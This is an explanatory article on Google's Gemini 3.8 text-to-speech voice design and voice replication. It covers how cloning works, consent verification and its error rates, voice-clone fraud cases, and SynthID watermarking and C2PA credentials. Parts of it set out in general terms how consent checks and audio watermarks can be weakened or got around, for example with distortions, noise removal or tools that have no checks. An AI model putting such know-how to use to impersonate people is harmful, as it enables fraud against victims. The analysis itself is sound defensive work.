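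Blocking names would be a fairly simple safeguard, but it would miss descriptions that leave out the person's name. To catch those, a company could compare each new voice with recordings of well-known people. It would have to decide whom to include and how similar a voice must be to get blocked, and it would sometimes block a voice that resembled a celebrity's only by chance.

### Remixing a voice

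Voice remixing changes an existing voice according to written instructions. Constantin reported at launch that it was "coming soon" and would adjust timbre, pitch, pace and accent. By 24 November, Google was offering it to developers, according to *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch* (Keverenge and AssembleDebug, 2026), which links to Google Cloud's documentation for the feature. Under the storage rules in Google's developer guide, using a voice as the base for a remix counts as activity and restarts the one-year period.

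Remixing adjusts an existing voice instead of creating a new one. If the museum likes its captain but finds her a little too hoarse, it could edit the description and create a new voice, but the result may sound like a different woman. A remix starts from the voice the museum already has. The museum would have to judge by ear how much the captain still sounds like herself after a large change, such as a new accent.

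The same ability could make imitation easier. Someone who had designed a voice fairly close to a celebrity's could adjust it in small steps instead of starting again each time.

### Voice creation in the Gemini app

Voice design has so far been mainly a tool for developers, but Google appears to be preparing something similar for users of its Gemini assistant. Keverenge and AssembleDebug found text for an unreleased "Create a voice" option in version 17.78.13 of the Google app for Android. The option would appear in the menu where people now choose one of Gemini's preset voices. Users would see the prompt "Describe how Gemini should sound", or could press "Surprise me" to get a voice without describing one.

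Keverenge and AssembleDebug couldn't switch the feature on, and Google may never release it. In July they found four unreleased sliders for the assistant's speed, energy, warmth and formality, and these still hadn't reached users by November. They don't know whether the new feature would use the 3.8 models. The assistant holds conversations, so it would need either a Live model that accepts designed voices or a separate TTS model to speak its replies.

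## How a speaker's voice is replicated from a recording

With voice replication, a historian who can't spend a week in a studio can still make an audiobook in her own voice. She records about half a minute of speech, and Flash TTS or Flash-Lite TTS reads the whole book in a copy of her voice.

### From a recording to a usable voice

The historian supplies two recordings, either in Google AI Studio or through a program: a reference recording, from which the model copies her voice, and a consent recording, in which she states her permission. Google's system compares the two before creating the voice. Willison quotes Google as asking for a 30-second sample of "your voice or a voice you have the rights to use", so her publisher could also submit the recordings for her. At 150 words a minute, a 30-second sample is about 75 words, or one short paragraph of her book.

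Google's *Class ReplicatedVoiceConfig*, a reference page for Java programmers, lists one accepted format for a voice sample, the same kind of WAV file that the 3.8 models output by default. A 30-second mono sample in this format takes up about 1.4 megabytes. The page covers replicated voices in general and doesn't mention the 3.8 models, so a developer should check whether they accept other formats before converting a large archive.

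Google sends back either an ID or a key for the finished voice. The style field and inline tags still work with a replicated voice, so the copy of the historian's voice can whisper or sigh even if she did neither in her sample.

Constantin mentioned replication only for Flash TTS, but Google's developer guide lists it for both models and gives "reliable voice replication" as a reason to choose Flash-Lite TTS. Switching models takes one change in the request, so the publisher could draft with the cheaper model and make the final version with the other. Google hasn't published a comparison of how closely each model matches the original speaker.

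Like Google, OpenAI asks customers for a consent recording and a short reference sample when they create a voice from a real person.

### Stored voices and developer-held keys

Google's *Voice replication* gives two ways to keep a replicated voice: "persistent voice IDs or stateless client keys". A stateless service keeps no record of a user between requests.

With the first option, which is the default, Google stores the voice on its servers and gives the developer an ID beginning with "voice_". The ID contains no voice data, so the developer can end use of the voice by deleting it from the servers. The same rules apply to stored replicated voices as to designed ones, including deletion after a year without use.

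A developer who turns storage off gets a key that begins with "voicekey_" and expires after seven days. The developer keeps the key and sends it with each request. These keys don't count toward the limit on stored voices.

Google's guide does not explain what a key contains, but a similar feature in an older Google product, *Chirp 3: Instant Custom Voice*, gives a good indication. Google Cloud describes that product's key as a string of text that represents the voice data itself. Several devices can use the same key at once, and a project can create any number of keys, at up to ten a minute. If the Gemini keys work the same way, the developer holds the voice in encoded form, and Google's server reads it again for each request. Google could enforce the seven-day limit by building an expiry date into the key.

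Google receives the speaker's voice under both options. It needs both recordings to create a key, and it receives the key again whenever the developer requests speech. Using a key changes what Google keeps afterwards. A clinic making a voice for a patient who is about to lose the ability to speak would probably want a stored voice, because the patient will need it for years. A museum that wants a visiting artist's voice for a weekend event could use a key and let it expire.

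Keys also make developers responsible for some of the security. The guide describes no way to cancel a key early, so a leaked key might keep working for up to a week. It is unclear whether a stranger could use it from another account.

If the historian's publisher needs six weeks to produce the audiobook, it has to make a new key at least every seven days, using the reference and consent recordings each time. It would therefore probably keep both files on its own computers. The publisher would then store more of her voice, in its original form, even though Google would store less.

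Other companies handle the data differently. The *Instant cloning* documentation from Typecast, a competing speech service, describes a system that calculates a numerical summary of the voice, returns an ID, and then uploads the original recording to cloud storage in the background. Someone who reads only that the service "extracts a speaker embedding" might not expect it to keep the recording too.

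### How a few seconds of speech can guide a model

Older methods of copying a voice trained a model further on hours of one person's speech. Newer methods leave the model unchanged and give it a sample of the voice as an extra input. Engineers call this zero-shot cloning because the model has had no training on the new speaker.

One way to supply the sample is as a speaker embedding, the list of numbers that engineers also use to measure voice drift. Let r be the reference recording and E a network that turns a recording into an embedding. The speech model then generates audio tokens from

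P(a₁, …, a_T | x, E(r))

where x is again the script. Engineers train E on recordings of thousands of people, so that it learns to keep what distinguishes speakers and to discard what changes from one sentence to the next, such as the words.

Google researchers Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) helped establish this approach in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*. They reduced a few seconds of speech to 256 numbers and used them to guide a separate speech model. The output resembled speakers who were not in the training data, but the system could not transfer their accents or fully separate a speaker's voice from the rhythm and intonation of the sample.

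The other way is to treat the sample as the beginning of a recording that the model has to finish. The codec turns the reference recording into audio tokens r₁, …, r_m. If y is the transcript of what the speaker said in it, the model generates

P(a₁, …, a_T | y, x, r₁, …, r_m)

The model receives the text of both passages but the audio of only the first, so it speaks the second as a continuation in the same voice. The tokens preserve much more of the recording than an embedding does. At 25 tokens a second, the likely rate of Google's older models, a 30-second sample would be 750 tokens.

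*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, a 2023 paper by Wang, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft, made this method widely known with a system called VALL-E. VALL-E needed only a three-second recording of a new speaker. Its codec divided each second into 75 slices and described each slice with eight codes, for a total of 1,800 codes. To generate speech, one part of the model predicted the first code of every slice in order. These first codes determined most of the content and voice, and a second part of the model filled in the other seven codes for each slice.

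The researchers trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English speech from about 7,000 people, far more than earlier systems of this kind used. On a five-point scale of similarity to the original speaker, listeners gave VALL-E's output an average of 4.38, compared with 3.45 for an earlier system and 4.5 for a second real recording of the speaker. VALL-E sometimes skipped, repeated or slurred words. Its training data consisted mostly of people reading audiobooks, and it did worse with speakers with strong accents.

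Current systems often combine the two methods or offer both. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a model trained on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages, over 80 times as much as VALL-E. The model can also copy a voice from three seconds of audio. A developer can give it only a speaker embedding, which requires no transcript, or can start the sequence with the sample and its transcript, which better preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

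Google has not disclosed which method the 3.8 models use. Its remark that they "anchor on the audio reference first" fits both methods. Google also keeps reference audio to rebuild voices after a model update, which fits both too, since a new model may need a new embedding or a new set of tokens. According to Soniox's *Voice cloning*, that speech company's customers must instead recompute a cloned voice themselves before using it with a newly released model.

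Chirp 3, a separate Google product, offers weak evidence of how the 3.8 models replicate a voice. Google Cloud warns that Chirp 3 reproduces the microphone's sound quality, the speaker's energy and even the pauses in a sample. An ideal speaker embedding would discard most of these, whereas a model that continues the recording would probably copy them. The 3.8 models may work differently from Chirp 3.

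### What 30 seconds captures and what it misses

Timbre is the easiest quality to copy because it is audible in every vowel. The size and shape of a speaker's throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and half a minute of speech gives the model dozens of examples of this effect. The speaker's usual pitch also becomes clear within a few sentences.

An accent takes longer to show, since some of its features appear only in particular words. Seventy-five words contain roughly 300 individual speech sounds, so the common ones occur many times. But the historian might not say any words like "bath" or "grass", whose vowel differs between northern and southern England. The model then has to infer the vowel from the rest of her accent and from similar speakers in its training data. It will often infer correctly for a common accent. But someone who grew up in Leeds and moved to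 London may mix northern and southern vowels unpredictably, and a friend would notice a wrong vowel even if the timbre was perfect.

This is a reason to choose the sample text carefully, since a passage with varied vowels, a question and a few names gives the model more information about the voice than 30 seconds of similar sentences. It may also be why Google asks for 30 seconds when Qwen's model needs three and Chirp 3 accepts at most ten, although Google does not give its reasons.

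Such a short recording captures little of a speaker's emotional range. If the historian reads calmly, the sample doesn't show how she sounds when she laughs or is angry. When a user requests anger in the style field, the model has to combine her timbre with what it has learned about how angry people generally sound. The result may sound wrong to people who know her, such as her sister, even if strangers find it convincing.

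For Chirp 3, Google Cloud recommends a lively sample, more expressive than the speech the developer wants to generate, because a flat sample produces a flat voice. If the 3.8 models behave similarly, the historian should read as she would to an audience.

Other vendors also recommend avoiding unusual sounds. Inworld, for example, asks for clear audio without whispering, coughing or several languages in one sample. Such sounds are too brief for the model to learn much from, and it may treat one as a normal part of the voice. A cough takes up a larger share of a 30-second recording than of an hour-long one.

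A copied voice can speak languages that are not in the sample. Soniox advertises that its clones keep a consistent identity across more than 60 languages, and the 3.8 models accept scripts in over 100. But if the historian recorded only English, the sample doesn't show how she speaks Spanish. The model could give her a native Spanish accent or an English one, and either would be a guess. A native accent is useful for dubbing, where viewers want to follow the story, but it would be a less faithful copy of someone who speaks Spanish with a strong English accent.

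Background noise is difficult because the model has no certain way to tell the voice from other sounds in the recording. The VALL-E system preserved the acoustic surroundings of the sample, so an echoing reference produced echoing speech. Google Cloud warns that a muffled recording leads to a muffled voice. In October 2026, a developer asked on Google's forum for built-in noise removal for custom voices. Cleaning the sample with other software first can help, but strong noise removal also removes quiet parts of the voice, such as breath and the ends of words. Recording again in a quiet room is usually better, if the speaker is still available.

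That is not always possible. A family that wants to restore the voice of someone who has lost it may have only old phone videos, with wind, music and other people talking.

### Whether listeners can tell a clone from the real voice

Researchers have tested cloned voices in two main ways. To measure likeness, they play listeners a real and a cloned recording and ask whether the same person is speaking in both. To measure realism, they play one recording and ask whether the voice is human or artificial. A clone can do well on one test and badly on the other, since a robotic voice may still be recognisable and a natural one may sound like somebody else.

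In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested listeners on voice clones made with ElevenLabs software. When listeners compared a clone with the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. When they had to decide whether a voice was artificial, they correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

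The 80% figure comes from listeners who did not know the speakers. People sometimes attribute two real recordings of a stranger to different people, so even a perfect clone would not score 100%. A parent or close colleague, who has heard the speaker in many moods, would be more likely to notice a difference.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared human voices with clones of real people's voices, made with commercial software, and with synthetic voices that had no human original. Listeners judged 58% of the clones to be human, compared with 62% of the real voices and 41% of the other synthetic voices.

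These percentages mean that listeners could hardly tell clones from real voices. Someone who heard equal numbers of each would have been right about 52% of the time, the average of 62% on the real voices and 42% on the clones. The same calculation gives about 60% for the other synthetic voices. Listeners also mistook more than a third of the real voices for machines. People who know that a test includes artificial voices become suspicious of real ones.

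Listeners did somewhat better in an older experiment. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, tested 529 people, who detected artificial speech 73% of the time. The decline since then is probably partly due to better speech models, but the experiments used different recordings and tasks, so the difference between the percentages doesn't measure how much the models improved.

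None of these studies tested Gemini 3.8, which Google released later. Their results also don't apply directly to phone calls or audiobooks. The victim of a scam call has no warning that the voice may be artificial, and a phone line removes some of the detail that could give it away. An audiobook listener has ten hours to notice that the narrator reads every sad sentence the same way, which the short clips in these experiments would not reveal.

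## How the consent check works and what it can miss

Listeners can hardly tell a good voice clone from the real voice, so a criminal can use a clone to impersonate somebody the victim trusts. In February 2025, fraudsters cloned the voice of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, and phoned wealthy Italians to ask for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, transferred nearly €1 million, which the police later traced and froze.

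That summer, the US State Department warned its embassies about an impostor using AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The impostor had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two of them.

It is hard to establish how much money people lose to scams that use cloned voices. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. But that figure also includes scams without cloned voices, such as fake emails and calls in which scammers use their own voices, and victims of a good clone may never learn that the voice was cloned.

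Crosetto and Rubio had given hours of recorded speeches and interviews, so anyone could have found 30 seconds of clean audio. Google therefore also asks for a recording of the voice's owner agreeing to the copying, which is harder to find.

### The statement of consent

According to Constantin, before Google's system creates a voice, it checks that the same person speaks in the reference recording and the consent statement. The historian should pass this check if she makes both recordings herself, but a stranger who takes her voice from a radio interview and reads the statement himself should fail it and get no voice.

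Google prescribes the wording of the consent statement for Chirp 3, its older voice-cloning product. The speaker must say "I am the owner of this voice" and consent to Google using it "to create a synthetic voice model". The recording can last up to ten seconds, and Google supplies translations of the statement in languages such as Spanish and Vietnamese. The wording for the 3.8 models may differ.

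A short fixed sentence is easy to read aloud and easy for software to check, but it leaves out most of what a speaker would want to settle. The Chirp 3 sentence names only Google, not the publisher who will use the voice, and it doesn't mention what the voice may say or how long it may be used. The historian would have to agree on those points with her publisher in a contract, which the consent check does not cover.

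The language of the consent statement could also be a problem. Flash TTS supports more than 130 languages and Flash-Lite TTS more than 100, according to Google's developer guide. If Google accepts the statement in only some of them, other speakers will have to consent in a second language and may not fully understand what they are reading out.

### How software decides whether two voices match

Engineers call the comparison of two voices speaker verification. The software usually starts by turning each recording into a speaker embedding.

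ExtendsClass warns that simply comparing frequencies or loudness would confuse the speaker's identity with the text, pauses and emotion. Engineers therefore use networks designed specifically to represent speakers, such as TitaNet.

The software then calculates how similar the two embeddings are. Call them e₁ and e₂. A common score is

s = (e₁ · e₂) / (|e₁| × |e₂|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom treats each list as an arrow and multiplies the two arrows' lengths, so that only their directions affect the score. Two arrows in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

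Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. If the historian's reference recording gave (3, 4) and her consent recording gave (4, 3), the score would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A stranger whose recording gave (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.7, the historian would pass and the stranger would fail.

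In practice, scores for two recordings of the same person overlap with scores for recordings of different people. A cold or a poor microphone can lower the score for one person's recordings, while recordings of two sisters may score high. Every threshold therefore allows both false acceptance, when the software matches two different people, and false refusal, when it rejects two recordings of the same person. Google may use a different formula, but any system that turns a score into a yes or no can make both errors.

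### What the errors would mean in practice

Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 use someone else's voice and 9,900 are legitimate. The error rates below are invented to show how changing the threshold affects the numbers.

| Threshold | False acceptance | False refusal | Impostors who pass | Legitimate users refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5% | 1% | 5 | 99 |
| Medium | 1% | 3% | 1 | 297 |
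| Strict | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1 on average | 990 |

At the medium threshold, the company stops 99 of the 100 impostors but also refuses 297 legitimate users, who make up three-quarters of the people it turns away. Its support staff would soon learn that most complaints about refusals are justified, and may then be too quick to override a correct refusal.

Legitimate users can try again. If the second result didn't depend on the first, only about nine of the 297 would fail twice. In reality more would, since someone who is hoarse one day will probably still be hoarse the next.

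The false acceptance rate also depends on who the impostors are. Engineers often measure it by pairing recordings of random strangers. A relative or a skilled mimic sounds more like the target, so a system with a 1% rate in the laboratory could have a considerably higher rate against them.

Google DeepMind calls the replication workflow "secure, consent-based" on its product page, but neither that page nor Google's main developer guide includes either error rate. A customer who has read only those pages can't tell which row of the table is closest to Google's system.

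Such results would fit naturally in the model card, but Google DeepMind publishes one card for the whole 3.8 audio family, and a safety score for the family would not show how well the consent check performs. An informative test would measure both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate at the threshold Google uses, because a system that refused everybody would have a false acceptance rate of zero. Results for different languages, relatives with similar voices and artificial speech would also help.

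### What a match does not prove

A match is evidence that both recordings contain the same voice. That rules out the simplest abuse, in which a user takes a recording of someone's voice from the internet and gives consent on that person's behalf.

The consent check doesn't show that the speaker consented freely. A call centre could tell its staff that it will replicate their voices and hand each of them the statement to read. An employee who reads it only because she fears losing her job would still produce a matching recording.

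The check also doesn't show that the speaker knew what they were agreeing to. An actor may record the consent statement for a museum guide and later hear his voice in a political advertisement. The check can't distinguish these uses because both rely on the same voice and statement, and it happens before anyone has written either script.

Consent can also become outdated. A publisher that uses the historian's stored voice at least once a year can keep it indefinitely with a single consent recording. The seven-day keys don't prevent this if Google accepts the same recording for each new key, because the publisher can then keep using the voice without the historian agreeing again or even knowing. If she changes her mind, she depends on the publisher to delete the voice or on Google to act on a complaint.

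Confirming that a live person made the statement is the hardest part of the check. An uploaded file might be old, edited or artificial. A voice clone that sounds like the speaker to a listener may also pass verification software. Engineers can add a separate detector for artificial speech, but it also makes errors and needs updating as speech models improve.

The consent check doesn't suit some requests. In October 2026, a developer asked on Google's forum whether a licensed synthetic voice could serve as the reference recording for Flash TTS. Such a voice has no human owner who can speak the consent statement. Whether the licence allows copying is a legal question that can't be answered by comparing two recordings.

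### What other companies require

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, reviewed six voice cloning products in March 2025. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, relied on the user's assurance, such as a ticked box, that they had the right to clone the voice. The other two, from Descript and Resemble AI, did more to make misuse difficult.

Speechify, best known for apps that read text aloud, has since changed its consent rules. Its old system for developers asked for a full name and an email address, which anyone can type. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes the change as a move from asserted to verified consent.

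Under the new system, Speechify issues a phrase for the speaker to read aloud. At first, its software checked only the words, so an account holder could read the phrase for the person in the voice sample. In 2026, Speechify began comparing the reader's voice with the sample too. According to its *API* notice, the check now fails if someone else reads the phrase. Developers can therefore no longer test their software by reading the phrase for another person's sample.

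Unlike a fixed sentence, each phrase works for only one request, so an old recording of a different phrase can't be used to create a new voice. According to Speechify's *Voice Cloning API*, even a refused request uses up the phrase, so the speaker must read a new one for the next attempt.

Speechify switched off the old system on 23 September 2026, the day Google released the 3.8 models. It normally gives developers 12 months' notice of such changes but gave less this time because it considered the unverified system "a safety liability". But voices that customers had already made kept working, including any whose creators had supplied only a name and an address.

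Microsoft requires a recorded statement for its personal voice feature and, like Google, uses it to verify the speaker. The speaker must acknowledge that the business using Microsoft's service creates and uses the voice. The speaker learns more from this than from the Chirp 3 sentence, which mentions only Google. The statement must be in the same language as the voice recordings.

Companies collect the statement in different ways. Descript, an audio and video editing program, lets users record it in the program or upload a file, which is useful when they are making a clone for someone else. The video company Runway has the speaker read a short script in its web app, according to its *Voice verification*. Recording in the app makes it a little harder to submit an old file, but the speaker has to be at a computer with the app open.

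In 2025, ElevenLabs checked consent differently for its two kinds of voice clone. For a professional clone, which needed at least half an hour of audio, the speaker had to read a text aloud so that ElevenLabs could compare the voices. An instant clone needed only a minute or two of audio and the user's confirmation that they had permission. The weaker check therefore applied to the clone that an impersonator would find easier to make, because it needed less audio.

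### How strict the check should be

The best argument for stricter checks is that some improvements require very little extra effort from most users. If the historian is already at her microphone, reading a new phrase takes her no longer than reading a fixed one. The phrase could also name the publisher and the book, which would make her consent more informed and the recording harder to reuse for another purpose.

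*Voice Cloning with Consent*, from the AI company Hugging Face, goes further by recommending a consent sentence of about 20 words that names the cloning model, recorded directly from a microphone with no option to upload a file. Some systems can now clone a voice from a single sentence, so the same recording could provide both the consent and the voice sample. There would then be no second recording to compare.

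This would lower the quality of some clones, because twenty words take about eight seconds to read, roughly a quarter of the length of Google's sample. It would also stop people from using a carefully made studio recording. A microphone rule can't guarantee that a live person is speaking. Consumer Reports' researchers got around one such requirement in their 2025 review.

If one sentence is enough to clone a voice, consent recordings need protection too. Speechify keeps them as proof of permission, which is useful if a speaker later denies agreeing. But a thief who obtained one would have a usable voice sample and, if the company uses a fixed sentence, a consent statement they could reuse.

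Strict checks mostly burden legitimate users. A dubbing studio in Seoul may have an actor's signed contract and excellent recordings but be unable to complete the check because the actor is asleep in Toronto. If each phrase can be used only once, the studio has to call the actor back after every failed attempt. Small studios with noisy rooms and older microphones will probably fail more often than large ones.

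The people who most need a replicated voice may have the most difficulty passing the check. A patient whose illness affects her speech might want to replicate her voice from recordings made five years ago. Her speech may have changed so much since then that the software treats the person reading the consent statement as someone else. A patient who can no longer speak can't record the statement at all. Lowering the threshold for everyone would help the first patient but not the second, and it would let more impostors through.

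Google's check also can't protect people from other companies' software, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS models, which anyone can download and run. The gang that cloned Crosetto's voice would probably have chosen a tool without a check rather than try to defeat one. Google's check is more useful against people who act on impulse, such as a pupil who wants to clone a teacher's voice, because they are less likely to install a model on their computer.

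A single-use phrase is a reasonable minimum because it makes casual misuse harder and takes most honest users a few seconds. A much stricter voice match is harder to justify as long as determined criminals can use other tools and patients can't easily do so. A company could review patients' requests by hand, using medical documents and a call with the family, but this takes staff time and an impostor could persuade the reviewer.

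## Watermarks and content credentials in the generated audio

Google also marks the generated audio, because no consent check stops every misuse. Constantin reported at launch that, according to Google, every clip from its Gemini Audio models carries the inaudible watermark SynthID. Audio in a replicated voice also carries C2PA content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file that state how it was made. The historian's audiobook in her own replicated voice would therefore leave Google's servers with both the watermark and the credentials, while one read by the ready-made voice Kore would have only the watermark.

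### How software finds a sound that nobody can hear

According to Google DeepMind's 2024 description, SynthID for audio converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It adds the watermark to the spectrogram, then converts the result back into a waveform. A loud sound makes a quieter one at a similar pitch hard to hear, and ElevenLabs, which also uses SynthID, says the watermark sits at frequencies where the existing sound masks it in this way.

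Google has not published the pattern, but an older method called spread spectrum shows the principle. Let s₁, …, s_N be the samples of the original recording and w₁, …, w_N a secret list of +1s and −1s in random order. The software adds a faint copy of the list, with strength α, to the recording:

yᵢ = sᵢ + αwᵢ

The detector knows the secret list. It multiplies each sample of the recording by the matching entry and takes the average:

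c = (y₁w₁ + … + y_N w_N) / N

The watermark's share of this average is exactly α, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. The speech is unrelated to the secret list, so its contributions are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel out. The average is therefore close to α for a marked recording and close to 0 for an unmarked one.

The speech cancels more completely in longer clips. If its typical strength is 1, averaging over N samples leaves a remainder of about 1/√N. Suppose the watermark's strength, α, is 0.01. At 24,000 samples a second, half a second of audio leaves a remainder of about 0.009, nearly as large as the watermark. Thirty seconds leaves about 0.001, which is small enough for the watermark to stand out clearly.

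As in speaker verification, the software compares the result with a threshold, say 0.005. An unmarked recording that scores above it is a false positive, and a marked one that scores below it is a missed detection. In this example, each error rate would be about one in 90,000 for 30-second clips but nearly three in ten for half-second clips.

A stronger watermark would be easier to find, but people might hear it. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, a study for the European Commission, Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) call this the basic trade-off in audio watermarking. They count SynthID among the newer watermarks that use neural networks. Engineers can train such a network on compressed or noisy recordings so that it learns to put the mark where it is likely to survive.

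### What Google has published and who can check a clip

Google first used SynthID for audio in November 2023, in its music model Lyria. By May 2026, SynthID had marked 60,000 years of audio, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

Google has published much more about its image watermark than about its audio watermark. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a Google paper, covers images but extends its conclusions about deployment and threats to audio. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that a version of the image watermark for partner companies reached a detection rate of 99.72% at a false positive rate of 0.1% in Google's own tests. Those figures can't be applied to speech. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the documents that accompany Google's public detector.

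Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, a platform that checked ten million unmarked clips would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

Google opened its detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026, two weeks after releasing the 3.8 models (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Previously, only selected testers such as journalists could use it. A user signs in and uploads a file in one of six audio formats, including WAV and MP3. The site shows whether it detected a watermark and which parts of the recording contain one. This would help a user find a synthetic sentence inserted into a real interview.

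People can also upload a clip to the Gemini assistant, Google Search or the Chrome browser and ask about its origin, according to Google DeepMind's product page, *Google SynthID*. Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the detector website covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

ElevenLabs is missing from that list even though it uses SynthID. The company says on its detector page that no other platform can currently detect its watermarks. Someone with a suspicious clip may therefore have to try several websites, and even if all of them return a negative result, the clip could still come from a model that adds no watermark.

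### The signed record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for content credentials. Suppose Google generates a chapter in the historian's voice. Software calculates a hash of the audio, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the recording. It puts the hash into a record with statements about the file, such as which tool made it. Google then signs the record with a private key that only Google holds.

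A player or website that supports the standard can check the record by recalculating the hash from the audio, checking the signature with Google's public key, and looking for the signer on a list of trusted organisations. If all three checks pass, it can show the listener that Google made the statements in the record and that nobody has changed the file since.

The signature doesn't prove that the statements are true. As Serra and colleagues point out, C2PA does not analyse the sound, so the listener has to trust the signer. The standard allows many details to be recorded, including the prompt and the editing history, but Constantin's report does not specify what Google records for a replicated voice, including whether the record mentions the consent recording.

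Ordinary processing can remove the credentials, so a missing record is weak evidence of a file's origin or of tampering. Converting a WAV file to MP3 changes the data, so the old hash no longer matches, and the new file may not include the record at all. The same happens when the historian's publisher trims the chapters and joins them, unless its editing software creates and signs a new record. Recording the audio again with a microphone produces a new file without credentials.

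A watermark could help recover credentials that have been stripped from a file. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, hopes to have SynthID added to C2PA's list of approved "soft bindings". A program could then find the watermark in the stripped file and use it to look up the original credentials in a database. This only works if the watermark identifies the individual file. ElevenLabs gives each file a unique pattern, but it is unclear whether Google does the same for Gemini audio.

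Some tools already read both marks. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, notes that Google has added a check for C2PA credentials to Gemini. OpenAI has a web page that checks images and audio for either mark, but only for content from OpenAI's own tools.

### A replicated voice on the telephone

Suppose a fraudster gets a replica of the historian's voice despite the consent check. He uses it to generate a plea for money, which he plays from a laptop into a phone call to her sister.

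The content credentials stay on the laptop because they are attached to the file, and the phone picks up only the sound. The SynthID watermark is part of the sound, so it travels with the voice, but each step weakens it. The loudspeaker and the room add noise and echo. A traditional phone line carries 8,000 samples a second, so it cannot carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz. The 3.8 models' default output reaches 12,000 hertz, so any part of the watermark in the upper two-thirds of that range is lost. The phone network then compresses the remaining audio.

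Some of the watermark may survive, since it is spread over many moments and frequencies, but it is unknown how often Google's detector would still find it. Detection is probably more likely when a company sends Google's audio straight into a phone system, because the sound doesn't pass through a loudspeaker and a room.

The sister can't check the call while she is listening. She would have to record it and upload the recording afterwards, when she may already have sent the money. A voicemail is easier to check because she already has a recording before she replies.

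Her phone company handles the audio during the call, but Google bans automated bulk checks on its public detector. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google was previewing a separate detection service for other companies' software with selected partners such as Shutterstock and Snap. Her phone could in principle check the audio for the watermark, but PPC Land notes that Google offers no way to run the detector on a user's own device.

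### How well audio watermarks hold up

*SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) tested nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion (109 variations in all), including noise, compression, re-recording through a loudspeaker and microphone, and processing with AI speech models. The watermarks generally worked well on undisturbed audio, although some had trouble with music. None of the nine withstood every distortion, and eight distortions were highly effective against all of them.

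SynthID was not among the nine, which all had publicly available code. Google has not released the code for its audio watermark, so outside researchers can't easily test it this way.

The study assumed that the attacker knew nothing about how the watermark worked and had no access to a detector. Google's detector is now public, so anyone trying to remove the watermark can check whether they have succeeded. The daily limits and the ban on automated checks slow this down.

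Wen and colleagues also argue that developers can't repair a watermark after releasing it, because files already in circulation keep the old version. Google partly addresses this problem for images. PPC Land explains that Google keeps the part that adds the mark fixed and retrains the detector to cope with new attacks. If Google does the same for audio, a better detector could recover some weakened marks, but not those that are completely gone.

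Serra and colleagues looked closely at two watermarks other than SynthID: Audiowmark, which uses traditional signal processing, and AudioSeal, a neural network from Meta. Both were close to 100% accurate on unaltered audio. But in a 2023 experiment that the study cites, common changes to the sound raised the share of Audiowmark's hidden bits that the detector misread from about 3% to 14%. Guessing would get 50% wrong, so most of the message was still readable.

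According to *CRAW* (2026), watermarks added after the audio is generated survive many ordinary distortions but fail almost completely under neural codecs and noise-removal networks. Some calling apps use noise-removal networks, so a watermark could disappear without anyone trying to remove it. *LambdaMark* (2026) suggests that existing audio watermarks share a weakness because they hide their pattern under louder sounds.

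Both papers propose a new watermark, so their researchers have a reason to stress the faults of the old ones. Their criticism is still relevant to SynthID, because Google says it adds an inaudible mark to a finished waveform. Google may have trained SynthID to resist these distortions, but outsiders can't tell without published tests.

The available evidence for SynthID's robustness comes from companies that use it. Fletcher reports that it survives compression, trimming and speed changes, and that it had a high detection rate and few false positives in ElevenLabs' tests, but he gives no figures. The mark probably survives ordinary sharing online, but it is unlikely to survive every deliberate attempt to remove it, since none of the nine watermarks in the 2025 study did.

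Forging a watermark is a separate risk. In March 2026, an independent developer reported a weakness in Google's image watermark that could also let people add it to pictures not made by AI. According to PPC Land, nobody had replicated the result. If something similar were possible with audio, a politician could have a genuine but embarrassing recording marked as synthetic and then deny saying the words. Fletcher says nobody can copy ElevenLabs' watermark onto audio that the company did not generate.

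### Tracing a recording and warning a listener

Watermarks are most useful for tracing a recording's origin after the fact. A journalist who receives a leaked recording of a minister can ask for the best available copy and spend a day checking it. A watermark found by Google's detector is strong evidence that the recording is at least partly synthetic. If the detector finds none, the recording may still come from another company's model, or heavy editing may have damaged the watermark.

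The public detector can link a clip to a participating company's AI, but it does not identify the customer who generated it. ElevenLabs says it can trace a clip from its own systems back to the user. To do the same, Google would need either a watermark that differs from file to file or records that it could match to the recording.

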